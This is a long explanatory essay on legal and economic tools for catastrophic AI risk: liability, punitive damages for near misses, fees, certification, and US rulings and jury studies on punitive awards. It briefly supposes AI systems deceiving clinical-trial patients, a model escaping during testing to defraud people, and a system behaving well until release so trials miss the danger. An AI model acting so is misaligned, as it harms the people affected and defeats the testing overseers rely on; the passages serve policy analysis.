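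Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability in full wherever it works at all and adding a tax only for the harm that escapes lawsuits. If the same division applied to harm that a firm cannot pay for, the tax in the trillion-dollar example would have to cover $1.8 billion a year, because the firm's expected liability is only $0.2 billion.

Trout's second proposal, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, is a fee of this kind for risks that no private insurer could cover. The government would act as insurer of last resort, and developers would pay it a fee for each large training run. Trout criticises the American government's fees for nuclear plants, which depended on maximum power output. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running a plant more safely.

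To price the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, so an expert who expects the rest to be honest does best by giving her real opinion. Because developers would want to report low risks, the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research, and public funds would add to the projects that attract the most contributors.

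The survey rewards honest answers, but honest experts can still all make the same mistake. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for an AI system trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based only on that question would have the same fault as the nuclear fees, because a developer could lower it by using less computing power but not by making the system safer. The survey would also need questions about each developer's precautions.

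### Safety rules

A rule that orders the firm to take the $0.5 million precaution works however little the firm owns. But the regulator has to know what the precaution costs as well as what it prevents. If the same precaution costs another firm $1.2 million, the rule makes that firm spend $0.2 million more than the precaution is worth. Rules also tend not to limit the amount of activity, so a factory that fits the required filter can still produce as much as it likes. If the firm is too poor to fear a fine, the state may need criminal penalties to enforce the rule.

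*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while liability is too weak when firms escape lawsuits or cannot pay. A rule can set a minimum level of safety, and liability can give firms a reason to exceed it where that is worthwhile.

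Minimum safety standards for AI can backfire if they are weak, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models such standards for a general-purpose developer and for the specialists that adapt its technology.

### Tort law at the centre or in the gaps

Lawyers who study AI disagree about which tool should come first. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law should fill gaps until proper regulation exists and support it afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation.

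They doubt that liability can deter harms larger than a company's resources, and note that judges sometimes refuse to impose "enormous" liability. A victim whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Election interference may leave nobody with an injury to sue over. Cases can take years, and most settle without producing a precedent. Developers may also avoid investigating their systems' dangers for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

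They still see advantages in lawsuits. A court can judge each case after the event, even if the technology has changed since the rules were written. Companies would also find it harder to win over many courts than one agency.

Weil replied that tort law should be at the centre. For very large harms, he proposed punitive damages for near misses. He answered the complaint that courts are slow by arguing that legislatures can write the new liability rules in advance. To deal with overconfident developers, he would require insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up the money instead.

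Weil's best argument is that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for safety measures nobody has discovered yet, because they pay for whatever harm remains. A regulator can order companies to follow established practices, but no known set of rules would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Weil rejects the nuclear model, which caps the operator's liability and relies on rules, for the same reason. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so that approach is less dangerous for nuclear power than it would be for AI.

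In *The limits of liability*, Weil also accepts that liability cannot supply enough safety research, because a company that makes a discovery cannot keep rivals from using it. Weil adds that liability has little effect on governments, or on foreign developers with no assets in the victims' country, and that a developer can't be held liable for publishing work that helps rivals catch up and so pushes the leading companies to take more risks.

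Both sides therefore want legislation, and both see a place for insurance and some direct rules. They disagree most about whether courts can charge developers for a catastrophe that has not happened. Where near misses are too unlikely for courts to do this, an insurance premium, a fee or a rule is needed instead.

### Benefits that developers are not paid for

Van der Merwe and his co-authors also worry that strict liability would discourage useful innovation. AI may bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer, and a firm that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may abandon a project that would do more good than harm.

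Suppose a system would earn its developer $3 billion, bring $4 billion of benefits to others and cause $5 billion of expected harm. A precaution costing $2 billion would halve the harm. The table leaves out the cost of raising the money for the subsidy.

| Policy | What the developer does | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | Does not release the system | $0 |
| Liability for half the harm | Releases it without the precaution | $2 billion |
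| Full liability and a $4 billion subsidy | Releases it with the precaution | $2.5 billion |

Lighter liability is better than losing the system, but it cannot produce the best result here, because the developer would release the system only if it had to pay for no more than 60% of the harm and would buy the precaution only if it had to pay for more than 80%. This supports Weil's reply that governments should leave liability alone and reward the benefits directly with grants, tax credits or prizes. He points out that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies.

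The reply holds only if the government can measure the benefits and is willing to pay for them. If neither is true, some reduction in liability may be the best policy. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give a more careful argument for reducing liability. They assume that courts make mistakes, so even good firms risk a damaging verdict. When an activity is worth more to society than to the firm, they find that regulators should sometimes assess firms in advance and set safety standards. Complying with the standards would then reduce a firm's liability, or in some situations remove it.

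### Private certification instead of lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, applies a similar bargain to AI. A government commission would license several private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards could not be sued over harm others caused by misusing its systems. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

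Ball argues against lawsuits partly because he expects AI to become as basic to the economy as the telephone, and victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. If developers had to pay for every foreseeable misuse of intelligence, it is hard to say which harms they would not have to pay for. He adds that juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and that lawyers go after the richest company involved. The federal scheme for vaccine injuries also delivers an estimated 85% of its money to victims, a far larger share than lawsuits do.

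The comparison with telephones is incomplete, because AI developers can do more about misuse than telephone companies can. Ball's own list of safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and making systems harder to trick. Van der Merwe and his co-authors warn that a legal shield of this kind gives companies less reason to go beyond the required standards, and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young.

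Competing certifiers might also attract customers by being lenient. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that all of a certifier's clients lose their protection if it loses its licence for negligence. That gives developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier, provided the commission is likely to catch it.

Ball's proposal would leave some of Weil's in place. The clinical trial in Weil's example went wrong because the system itself deceived patients, and Ball accepts that a developer should be liable if, for instance, its model escapes during testing and defrauds people. The shield would matter most if a terrorist used a certified developer's system to build a bioweapon. The victims could no longer win any damages from the developer by proving only ordinary negligence.

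### Economic models of AI

Several economists have built formal models of how to regulate AI, and they disagree about liability. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a new technology's risks as industries adopt it, and find that adoption should be gradual. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms that do not bear all the damage make the wrong choices about adoption. In the 2023 version, Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying one policy to every industry helps but is generally not enough.

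*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models research on two competing technologies, either of which might prove harmful. In the first version, Gans finds that liability and other measures that apply after the harm do better than advance restrictions in most cases, because they can be applied once people know which technology is dangerous. But the case for waiting is weaker if the harm would be more than the firm could pay for.

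*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the newest of these models (October 2026), compares ways of making an AI provider invest in safety. It finds that audits and fines increase the investment without costing the government extra money, but reduce profits and might slow AI adoption. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, but cost the public money.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) assumes that nobody is sure how much harm an AI system will do to others. In its model, neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval is enough on its own. If testing is cheap, combining mandatory testing with liability comes close to the best result, even when developers can lose only a limited amount. The paper's recommendation has changed over several versions.

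By May 2026, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) had dropped liability from the policy they proposed. They now emphasise that developers and regulators disagree about the risks. A tax cannot achieve the best result, because regulators cannot see what each developer believes. They propose instead that the regulator first decide whether to allow a system's immediate release or only a limited trial, and after a trial decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best possible result without requiring the developer to pay for a catastrophe. But the trial must reveal the danger, which is least likely with a system that behaves well until its release.

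## Court rulings: what American law lets juries award

The economists' formula for punitive damages uses the harm and the chance that the firm will have to pay for it, but American courts begin by asking how badly the defendant behaved. The courts' approach goes back to English cases of 1763 about officials who had abused their powers. In one, the judge upheld a jury's award of £300, although he thought £20 might have covered the injury. The US Supreme Court recounted this history in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), a case about the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

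Most American courts now allow punitive damages only for outrageous conduct, such as malice or recklessness. Some also accept gross negligence, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. A firm is reckless if it knows the facts that make its conduct highly dangerous and goes ahead anyway, whether or not it recognizes the danger.

This requirement is poorly suited to deterrence. If the firm that contaminated the town's wells was merely careless, it owes compensation in the one case in four that succeeds and no punitive damages. It therefore expects to pay $25 million for each $100 million of harm, and even a jury that understood the formula could not award punitive damages to make up the difference.

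The requirement of human malice or recklessness is a bigger obstacle in AI cases. In Weil's clinical-trial example, the AI system deceived the patients, but its developer's staff may not have deceived anyone. They may have been careless, or taken every precaution a court would call reasonable. Weil would allow punitive damages without human malice or recklessness, which would be a large change in the law.

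The law is also unsettled on whose recklessness can make a company liable for punitive damages. In *Exxon*, the justices divided equally over whether maritime law makes a shipowner pay punitive damages for a captain's recklessness, so the lower court's ruling against the company stood but did not become a precedent. To deter recklessness, the law should usually make the company pay, because the company decides whom to put in charge of a tanker and how closely to supervise him.

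### Harm that could have happened

The most helpful precedent for near misses is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, had agreed to pay Alliance a 22% royalty on production from a piece of land. It then tried to renegotiate by paying another company $6,000 for a worthless deed and suing over who owned the drilling rights. Alliance's only loss was $19,000 in legal costs. The jury added $10 million in punitive damages, about 526 times that loss.

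The Supreme Court upheld the award. Justice John Paul Stevens compared it with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked, which Alliance put at between $5 million and $8.3 million. Even if the loss would have been only $1 million, the award was 10 times that amount. He quoted an example from the West Virginia courts in which a jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars against a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. Stevens would also have counted the harm to other victims if similar conduct went undeterred.

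Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy voted to uphold the award mainly because TXO had acted deliberately, and two more justices thought the Constitution put no limit on the size of punitive damages. Later majorities accepted that potential harm matters but described it more narrowly.

Stevens also counted the whole potential loss, whereas an economist would multiply it by the chance that the scheme would succeed. The difference is modest for a scheme that might well have worked. But for a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the economist would count $2 billion, while Stevens's approach would count the full $1 trillion.

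### The multiplier reaches the Supreme Court

Three years later, in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the Court struck down a punitive award as too large for the first time in decades. Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, had bought a BMW without being told that it had been repainted. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages. Gore had argued for that figure by multiplying his $4,000 loss by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars BMW had sold as new, a method that resembled the damage multiplier. But only 14 of those sales were in Alabama, and many of the others were lawful where they took place. Alabama's highest court cut the award to $2 million, but the US Supreme Court found that still grossly excessive, at 500 times the compensation.

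The majority told courts to consider three things:

- how reprehensible the conduct was
- how the punitive award compares with the plaintiff's actual or potential harm
- how it compares with civil penalties for similar conduct

BMW had not physically hurt anyone, and the maximum fine under Alabama's deceptive trade practices law was $2,000. The Court's underlying concern was fair notice, meaning that a firm should be able to predict how severe its punishment might be. Economists want predictable awards for a different reason, because an award that nobody could have foreseen did not influence the firm's precautions.

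The ruling left room for the multiplier, because the majority accepted that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for himself and two others, cited Shavell and Cooter and described how a jury might use their theory: estimate the total harm, divide it by the number of successful lawsuits and add legal costs. The 14 Alabama sales did $56,000 of harm and two buyers had won cases, so the method gives $28,000 a case before legal costs. Breyer suggested that an award based on such a theory might have earned more deference, but the Alabama courts had not used one. When the case went back to Alabama, the state's highest court settled on $50,000.

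In *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001), the Supreme Court held that appeals judges must decide for themselves whether a punitive award is constitutional, instead of deferring to the trial judge. Cooper had advertised a new pocket tool with photographs of a modified Leatherman, and a jury had awarded $50,000 in compensation and $4.5 million in punitive damages, 90 times as much.

Leatherman might have argued that the amount needed for deterrence is a fact, and that the Constitution protects a jury's findings of fact. The Court considered this argument, citing Polinsky and Shavell, and rejected it. It said that juries do not normally engage in "such a finely tuned exercise of deterrence ...", and that people may want to deter offensive conduct even where doing so is economically inefficient. The first point describes juries that haven't been asked to use the formula, so it doesn't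 settle what a court should do if a legislature told juries to use it.

*Cooper* also shows how judges may treat estimates of potential harm. Leatherman pointed to the $3 million in gross profits that Cooper expected over five years, but the Court thought it unrealistic to attribute all those sales to a photograph. A plaintiff who claims that a near miss could have become a trillion-dollar disaster should expect similar questions about each step from one to the other.

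### Single-digit ratios

The numerical limit that lawyers now cite comes from *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell caused a crash that killed one man and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, assured him that his assets were safe, refused to settle for his $50,000 policy limit, and lost at trial. Its lawyer then suggested that he put his house up for sale, although the company eventually paid the whole judgment. Campbell and his wife sued State Farm, and the Utah courts ultimately awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

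Utah's highest court had defended the award partly because, it said, State Farm's practices were so well hidden that the company would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Taken literally, that figure would have allowed an award of about $50 billion under the multiplier. The US Supreme Court answered that this argument had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered. That answer came close to rejecting the multiplier itself. An economist could instead have objected to the 1-in-50,000 figure, since the Campbells could point to no testimony of harm to other people in Utah. Economists filed briefs on both sides. Polinsky joined one asking the Court to reverse the award, and Hylton filed one asking it to affirm.

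The Court declined to set a fixed maximum but said that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. It said that when compensation is substantial, the Constitution may allow punitive damages only equal to it. It repeated that a very bad act that causes only a small economic loss can justify a higher ratio. Utah's court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million, roughly nine times the compensation.

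Judge Posner's ruling in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging*, the bedbug case, came six months later. *Seventh Circuit Affirms Large Punitive Award After State Farm* (2003), a contemporary note on the decision, points out that the appeal court treated *State Farm*'s single-digit language as discretionary and let a ratio of 37 stand. The two rulings are compatible, because each guest's compensatory damages were only $5,000, hardly worth a lawsuit by themselves. Each guest's total came to $191,000, and Posner suspected that the jury had charged the motel $1,000 for each of its 191 rooms. He wrote that any amount would be arbitrary without guidelines.

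### Harm to people outside the case

If one victim in four sues, the simplest way to apply the multiplier is to charge the firm for the other three. *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) makes that very difficult. Gillman, Graber and Whittington describe the background in their *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*. Jesse Williams smoked Marlboros and died of lung cancer in 1997, and his widow accused the company of deceiving customers for forty years about the danger. The company asked the judge to tell jurors not to punish it for the effects of its conduct on other people. The judge did not, and the jury awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages.

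The Supreme Court set the judgment aside by five votes to four. It held that a jury may consider the risk to others when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was, but may not punish the defendant directly for injuring people who are not part of the case. The justices did not decide whether the ratio of about 97 was too high, according to Troutman's *Bad Faith* (2007), a law firm's note on the ruling. Oregon's highest court later upheld the award again on other grounds, and in 2009 the US Supreme Court let that decision stand.

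The rule is meant to be fair to the defendant, and it also keeps the firm from paying twice for the same harm if the other victims sue later. The justices could have prevented double payment by deducting earlier awards from later ones, but their rule protects the firm even when the other victims will never sue, which is when the multiplier is most useful.

### The *Exxon Valdez*

In *Exxon*, the jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages after a captain who had been drinking left the bridge and his tanker ran aground. An appeals court halved the award. The Supreme Court put the relevant compensation at $507.5 million and cut the punitive damages to the same amount. It chose this one-to-one ratio because juries and judges typically award somewhat less in punitive damages than in compensation. The Court based the limit on maritime law, not the Constitution, and applied it only to reckless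 conduct that was neither malicious nor driven by profit.

The result was closer to the economists' view than the reasoning was. The justices noted that a spill this large was bound to bring prosecutions and private lawsuits, so larger awards were not needed to encourage people to sue, as they may be for wrongs that might otherwise go unpunished. Polinsky and Shavell would go further and award no punitive damages in such a case unless compensation had left out part of the harm. Justice Stevens raised that possibility in his partial dissent and pointed out that maritime law often denies compensation for purely economic losses.

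Courts allow higher ratios when individual claims are too small to be worth bringing. In a footnote that matters well beyond shipping, the majority said that this reason is weaker when victims can sue together as a class, and that for a class recovery of $500 million, the constitutional limit "may well be 1:1".

### State limits, insurance and other countries

Many states set limits of their own. When the Court surveyed them in 2008 for *Exxon*, Nebraska banned punitive damages entirely, and Louisiana, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Washington allowed them only where a statute said so. Virginia capped them at $350,000, which would add 0.35% to the bill for a $100 million accident. Other states capped the punitive ratio, most often at 3. Oklahoma's cap did not apply to intentional, malicious and life-threatening conduct. California, where several leading AI developers are based, has no general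 cap.

A cap on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages limits how far a court can correct for firms escaping liability. If the ratio cannot exceed r, a court can follow the formula only when the firm's chance of paying is at least 1/(1 + r). The table uses the 2008 state limits.

| Highest ratio allowed | Example | Lowest chance of paying that it can fully correct | Share of the harm a firm expects to pay if its chance of paying is 10% |
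|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colorado; reckless oil spills under *Exxon* | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | Ohio | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | Most common state ratio | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | Missouri | 17% | 60% |
| 9 | Top of the single-digit range in *State Farm* | 10% | 100% |

The firm with the contaminated wells pays for one leak in four, so punitive damages would need to be three times compensation to make it bear the full cost of its leaks. But its $100 million of compensation is substantial, so a court might limit punitive damages to the same amount. With total damages of $200 million, the $0.5 million precaution would reduce the firm's expected liability by exactly $0.5 million a year, so buying it would leave the firm financially no better or worse off.

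Some states take part of the punitive damages. Georgia takes 75% in product liability cases, after deducting a share of the legal costs, and Oregon sends 70% of most punitive awards to public funds. This fits the economic theory, because the firm still pays the whole award.

States also disagree about whether a firm can insure against punitive damages. California and New York generally forbid it when the damages are for the firm's own misconduct, because the wrongdoer would not be punished if an insurer paid. Other states, such as Tennessee, allow it. The ban makes sense when an award punishes malice, but if the award is meant to charge a developer for catastrophic risk, the ban would give insurers less reason to check the developer's precautions.

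Punitive awards are rarer and smaller outside the United States. English courts allow them when government officials abuse their power, when a statute provides for them, and when a defendant expected to profit by more than the compensation it would owe. The last category is closest to the economists' concern. English punitive awards rarely exceed three times the compensation. At the time of *Exxon*, France, Germany, Austria and Switzerland did not award punitive damages, and courts in Germany, Italy and Japan had refused to enforce American awards. In 2017, Italy's highest court accepted that such awards are not automatically contrary to public policy. An American judgment against a foreign AI developer could still be hard to collect.

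### Two billion dollars for a near miss

In the clinical-trial example, 100 patients suffer $10 million of harm, and the court finds a 0.2% chance that the AI system would have caused a $1 trillion catastrophe. The patients ask for $2 billion in punitive damages, 200 times their compensation. Apart from constitutional limits, they have to show malice or recklessness, and a state cap may apply.

The patients' lawyers would start with *TXO*, which gives the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd but only breaks a pair of glasses. They would argue that releasing a dangerous AI system is similar, and that the patients' injuries, like the broken glasses, are only part of the harm it risked. If punitive damages should be compared with the expected harm to everyone, the ratio is about 1. The lawyers could add that the award follows from a stated theory, as Breyer wanted, and that an AI system's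 deception is hard to detect.

But the potential harm has to be the plaintiffs' own. Under *State Farm*, courts compare the punitive award with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and the Court explained in *Williams* that this was what it had meant in *TXO*. If a $1 trillion loss fell equally on about 340 million Americans, each would lose roughly $2,900, and the 100 patients would lose $294,000 between them. Adding all of that to their $10 million, with no discount for probability, lowers the ratio only from 200 to 194, because nearly everyone the catastrophe would have hurt is outside the case.

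State borders cause a similar problem. Under *Gore*, an award must serve the state's interest in protecting its own consumers and economy, but most of the harm from a national catastrophe would fall in other states. A court in the state where the developer made its decisions would have a stronger claim to regulate those decisions than the Alabama courts in *Gore* had to regulate sales in other states, but it would still have to explain why its award covered the risk to the whole country.

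*Mathias* gives little support for a high ratio here. Its ratio of 37 rested on small claims that few guests would have pursued, whereas these patients have claims of $100,000 each and can sue together. The comparison with civil penalties also weighs against a large award. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which gives a developer little notice that it could owe $2 billion.

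A court that followed these precedents would probably reduce the award to between $10 million and $90 million. In 2025, a federal jury in Miami awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, so the ratio of punitive damages to compensation was just under 5, which is within the same range of ratios.

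With a $90 million award, the developer would pay 4.5% of the expected catastrophic harm, even if a near miss was certain. The effect on its incentives is worse than that percentage suggests, because once the limit applies, the award is nine times the patients' compensation, whatever the risk of catastrophe was. If the developer halved the catastrophic risk without changing the harm to patients, the correct award would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, but the actual award would stay at $90 million. The developer would therefore have a reason to protect patients but no additional reason to prevent the catastrophe.

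### A statute or a civil fine

A legislature could remove several of these obstacles by dropping the requirement of malice or recklessness, lifting any state cap, and requiring juries to use a published formula. Developers would then have fair notice, and juries would face the kind of constraint that Breyer found missing in Alabama.

Courts have also been more willing to uphold penalties fixed by statute than amounts chosen by juries. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld a statutory penalty of $75 for overcharging a passenger 66 cents, a ratio of about 114. The justices in *TXO* still treated that case as good law. However, if a statute merely authorised juries to award punitive damages of any size, the constitutional limits would still apply. Even if the statute set the amount by formula, plaintiffs would be collecting money for a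 risk to other people, and a court might find that *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) forbids it.

A civil fine avoids that objection, because the government can sue on behalf of everyone who was at risk. If Congress created the fine, state borders would not matter, since the Court accepted in *Gore* that Congress may set policy for the whole nation. The government could also sue when nobody had been hurt, as in the earlier example of the bioweapon plot that the police stop.

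The fine would have to satisfy the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. The Court asks whether a fine is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence, according to *Cooper*. There is a good argument that a fine equal to the expected harm is proportional, but no court has ruled on a fine for a catastrophe that did not happen. The same amendment might apply to punitive damages if the state takes a share. The Court exempted them, as *Exxon* restates, because the government had neither brought the case nor had a right to any of the money. A legislature that diverted most of a near-miss award to the public could therefore subject the award to a second constitutional limit.

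Legislators would also have to set the amount carefully. In *Cooper*, Leatherman argued that each of thousands of advertisements was a separate violation, with a fine of up to $25,000 each, while Cooper said there was only one violation. The justices leaned towards Cooper's reading. Likewise, if the fine were $1 million per violation, a firm that released a system that could have killed thousands of people might pay only $1 million. To charge firms for catastrophic risk, the law would need to base the fine on expected harm, which officials would have the same trouble estimating as juries do.

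## Experiments and court records: how juries and judges set awards

Under the economists' formula, a jury should award more when the firm was likely to escape liability and nothing extra when it was certain to pay. Psychologists have looked for this pattern by giving hypothetical cases to people eligible for jury service, and legal scholars have looked for it in verdicts from real trials. Neither group has found it, and the two disagree about whether awards follow other patterns.

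### Agreement on blame, disagreement on dollars

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran the best-known experiments with David Schkade and the law professor Cass Sunstein. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) gives the technical account of the first one, and *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) covers its legal implications. The researchers recruited 899 registered voters in Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short cases in which a company had injured a customer and already owed $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's conduct was and a second rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group chose an amount of punitive damages.

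The ratings of men and women, rich and poor, and white, black and Hispanic respondents put the cases in almost the same order. The researchers then simulated juries by drawing random groups of 12 answers and treating the middle answer as each jury's verdict. When two sets of these juries judged the same cases, their punishment ratings had a correlation of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement), but their dollar awards had one of only 0.42. In one case, a small child swallowed allergy pills from a bottle falsely labelled childproof, and the simulated juries' awards against a large manufacturer ranged from about $500,000 to $15 million.

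Sunstein and colleagues blame the dollar scale for the variation in awards. A rating scale has a top, so jurors know roughly what a 5 means, but they have no guide to whether a 5 is worth $1 million or $20 million. Answers also vary when people rate the loudness of sounds with any numbers they like, but they vary much less if the experimenter first plays a reference sound and gives it a number.

Some of the variation was systematic but did not follow the formula, which ignores a defendant's wealth. In the allergy-pill case, the median award was $2 million against a large firm and $900,000 against a medium-sized one.

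### Deliberation

Real jurors talk to each other before they decide, which might bring their figures closer together. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, tested this with 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, in 509 juries, nearly all with six members. Each jury watched a video of one of 15 injury cases. Compensation was again $200,000 in every case. The members wrote down their own verdicts, and the jury then had 30 minutes to agree on one.

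| Case | Median award by individuals | Median award by juries | Range of jury awards (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaman injured by molten sulphur | $1.5 million | $10 million | $1 million to $50 million |
| Child swallows allergy pills | $1 million | $4 million | $1 million to $50 million |
| Airbag opens unexpectedly | $200,000 | $500,000 | $1 to $25 million |
| Secretary ill from monitor radiation | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 to $5 million |

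Deliberation raised the awards in the serious cases and made them more varied. About a fifth of the verdicts were at least as high as the highest figure any juror had written down before deliberating. Psychologists call this group polarization, in which people who lean one way tend to lean further after talking to others who agree with them. Juries were also more lenient in the mildest cases than their members had been individually, but the main effect was upward because an award can't go below zero and has no upper limit.

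Differences between the cases explained only about 6% of the variation in dollar awards but almost half of the variation in punishment ratings. Even among juries that gave the same rating, 4 out of 8, most awards ranged from $200,000 to $5 million.

### Whether jurors use the chance of escape

A separate experiment, *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman 1999), bears most directly on the multiplier. It gave three injury cases to 699 people in Phoenix. Participants read that, according to research, a company pays in such situations one time in 5, one in 10 or one in 100. Compensation was always $200,000, so the award the formula requires is easy to calculate. The last column below shows how much of the harm a firm would expect to pay for if every jury gave the typical award.

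| Chance that the firm pays | Punitive damages under the formula | Typical award by mock jurors | Share of the harm the firm would expect to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $0.8 million | $1.01 million | 121% |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $0.97 million | 59% |
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $0.89 million | 5% |

The typical award is a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few huge figures. The awards hardly changed, even though the chance of paying was the only number that varied between versions and jurors were instructed that deterrence was one purpose of the award. The small differences were in the wrong direction and not statistically significant.

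Nobody had told these jurors what to do with the number, but a second study in the same paper makes it less likely that they would have used it if they had understood why it mattered. The participants were 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where the first-year course covers the economics of deterrence. They read about a judge who cancelled $300,000 in punitive damages against a grossly reckless employer because the injured worker had been certain to sue. About 85% disagreed with the judge, and three-quarters opposed higher tax penalties in a state with fewer tax inspectors. Most of the students therefore rejected the theory even though they knew it. However, they were not asked about raising an award because most victims never sue, which might have been more popular.

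Judges may share these intuitions. Schkade and colleagues describe earlier research in which people set a penalty for a company that made a vaccine or a birth control pill. Most chose the same penalty whether it would make the product safer or drive it off the market, leaving only less safe products. A group of judges did the same.

The economist Kip Viscusi instructed mock jurors to use Polinsky and Shavell's formula, and many did not follow it. He had already argued, in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998), that economists' reasons for punitive damages call for refined judgments that are probably beyond a jury's competence. In another of his experiments, jurors punished companies for comparing the cost of a safety measure with the value of the lives it would save, even when the comparison was sound. A company that put a higher value on life could face a larger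 award, apparently because jurors used that value as a starting point. This is awkward for the accident model, in which a firm finds the right level of care by comparing those costs and benefits.

### Exxon's money

Exxon paid for part of this research while it was appealing the $5 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez* spill. According to Grist's *Academics Up in Arms Over Exxon-Funded Research*, the company hired at least nine academics, who published 13 papers. Kahneman, Schkade, Sunstein and Viscusi disclosed Exxon's support in their articles. Exxon's money went to the experiment with 699 jurors but not to the study of Chicago students.

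When the case reached the Supreme Court, two groups cited the research in their briefs without saying who had paid for it. Justice David Souter listed several of the studies in a footnote and wrote that the Court would not rely on them because Exxon had paid for part of the work. Mauro (2008) reported the reactions in *Souter Causes Stir With Footnote in 'Exxon' Case*. Sunstein thought Souter was right not to rely on work partly funded by a party to the case. Sunstein had said in 1999 that he received only travel expenses for his study and kept editorial control. A lawyer for Exxon said the company had wanted to encourage good research and had not stopped anyone from writing what they wanted.

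William Freudenburg, a sociologist who had also taken money from the company, gives a less reassuring account in *Seeding Science, Courting Conclusions* (2005). He describes how the company funded well-known scholars so that it could cite their articles on appeal. Mauro reports that an official asked Freudenburg for papers showing that punitive damages were a poor approach. But the company also praised his independence, and Freudenburg came to suspect that this praise influenced scholars more effectively, because it encouraged them to keep seeing themselves as impartial. A company can also bias a literature without asking for any particular conclusion. If it pays for research on the failings of juries and nobody pays for research on their strengths, the literature will be one-sided even if the studies are honest.

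In *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, Epstein and Clarke (2010) argue that courts should judge research by its methods rather than its funding. Ignoring work because its authors disclosed their funding rewards those who don't disclose theirs. Epstein and Clarke also point out that the Court relied on another study with four authors from the National Center for State Courts, which had received donations from the ExxonMobil Foundation for at least twenty years. They are right that readers cannot tell from a study's funding whether its results are wrong, but the funding is a good reason to ask what the experiments left out.

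Neil Vidmar, a law professor at Duke, raised that question in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004). He objected that the cases were very short, favoured the plaintiff and left out the defendant's own proposal for damages. The Phoenix jury study did include a paragraph of closing argument from each side. Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviewed the book that collected these studies. He accepted that many of the findings agreed with other research, but thought the authors' opinions had slanted how they presented the findings.

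### Real verdicts

Vidmar mainly complained that the researchers had largely ignored real trials, in which punitive damages are uncommon and usually modest. Researchers at the American Bar Foundation examined more than 25,000 jury verdicts and found punitive damages in about 5% of them. Juries in some counties awarded punitive damages in about a quarter of the cases that plaintiffs won, while juries in others never did.

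Punitive damages are even rarer in cases about dangerous products. Landes and Posner, in *New Light on Punitive Damages* (1986), counted 359 such cases in appeal courts and found only seven in which punitive damages survived. In their first federal sample, trial courts had awarded punitive damages ten times, and the appeal courts reversed six of those awards and sharply cut a seventh.

Vidmar and Mary Rose studied 270 punitive awards in Florida between 1988 and 2000.

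| Type of case | Number of awards | Median punitive award | Median punitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor accidents (mostly drunk drivers) | 63 | $22,000 | 0.1 |
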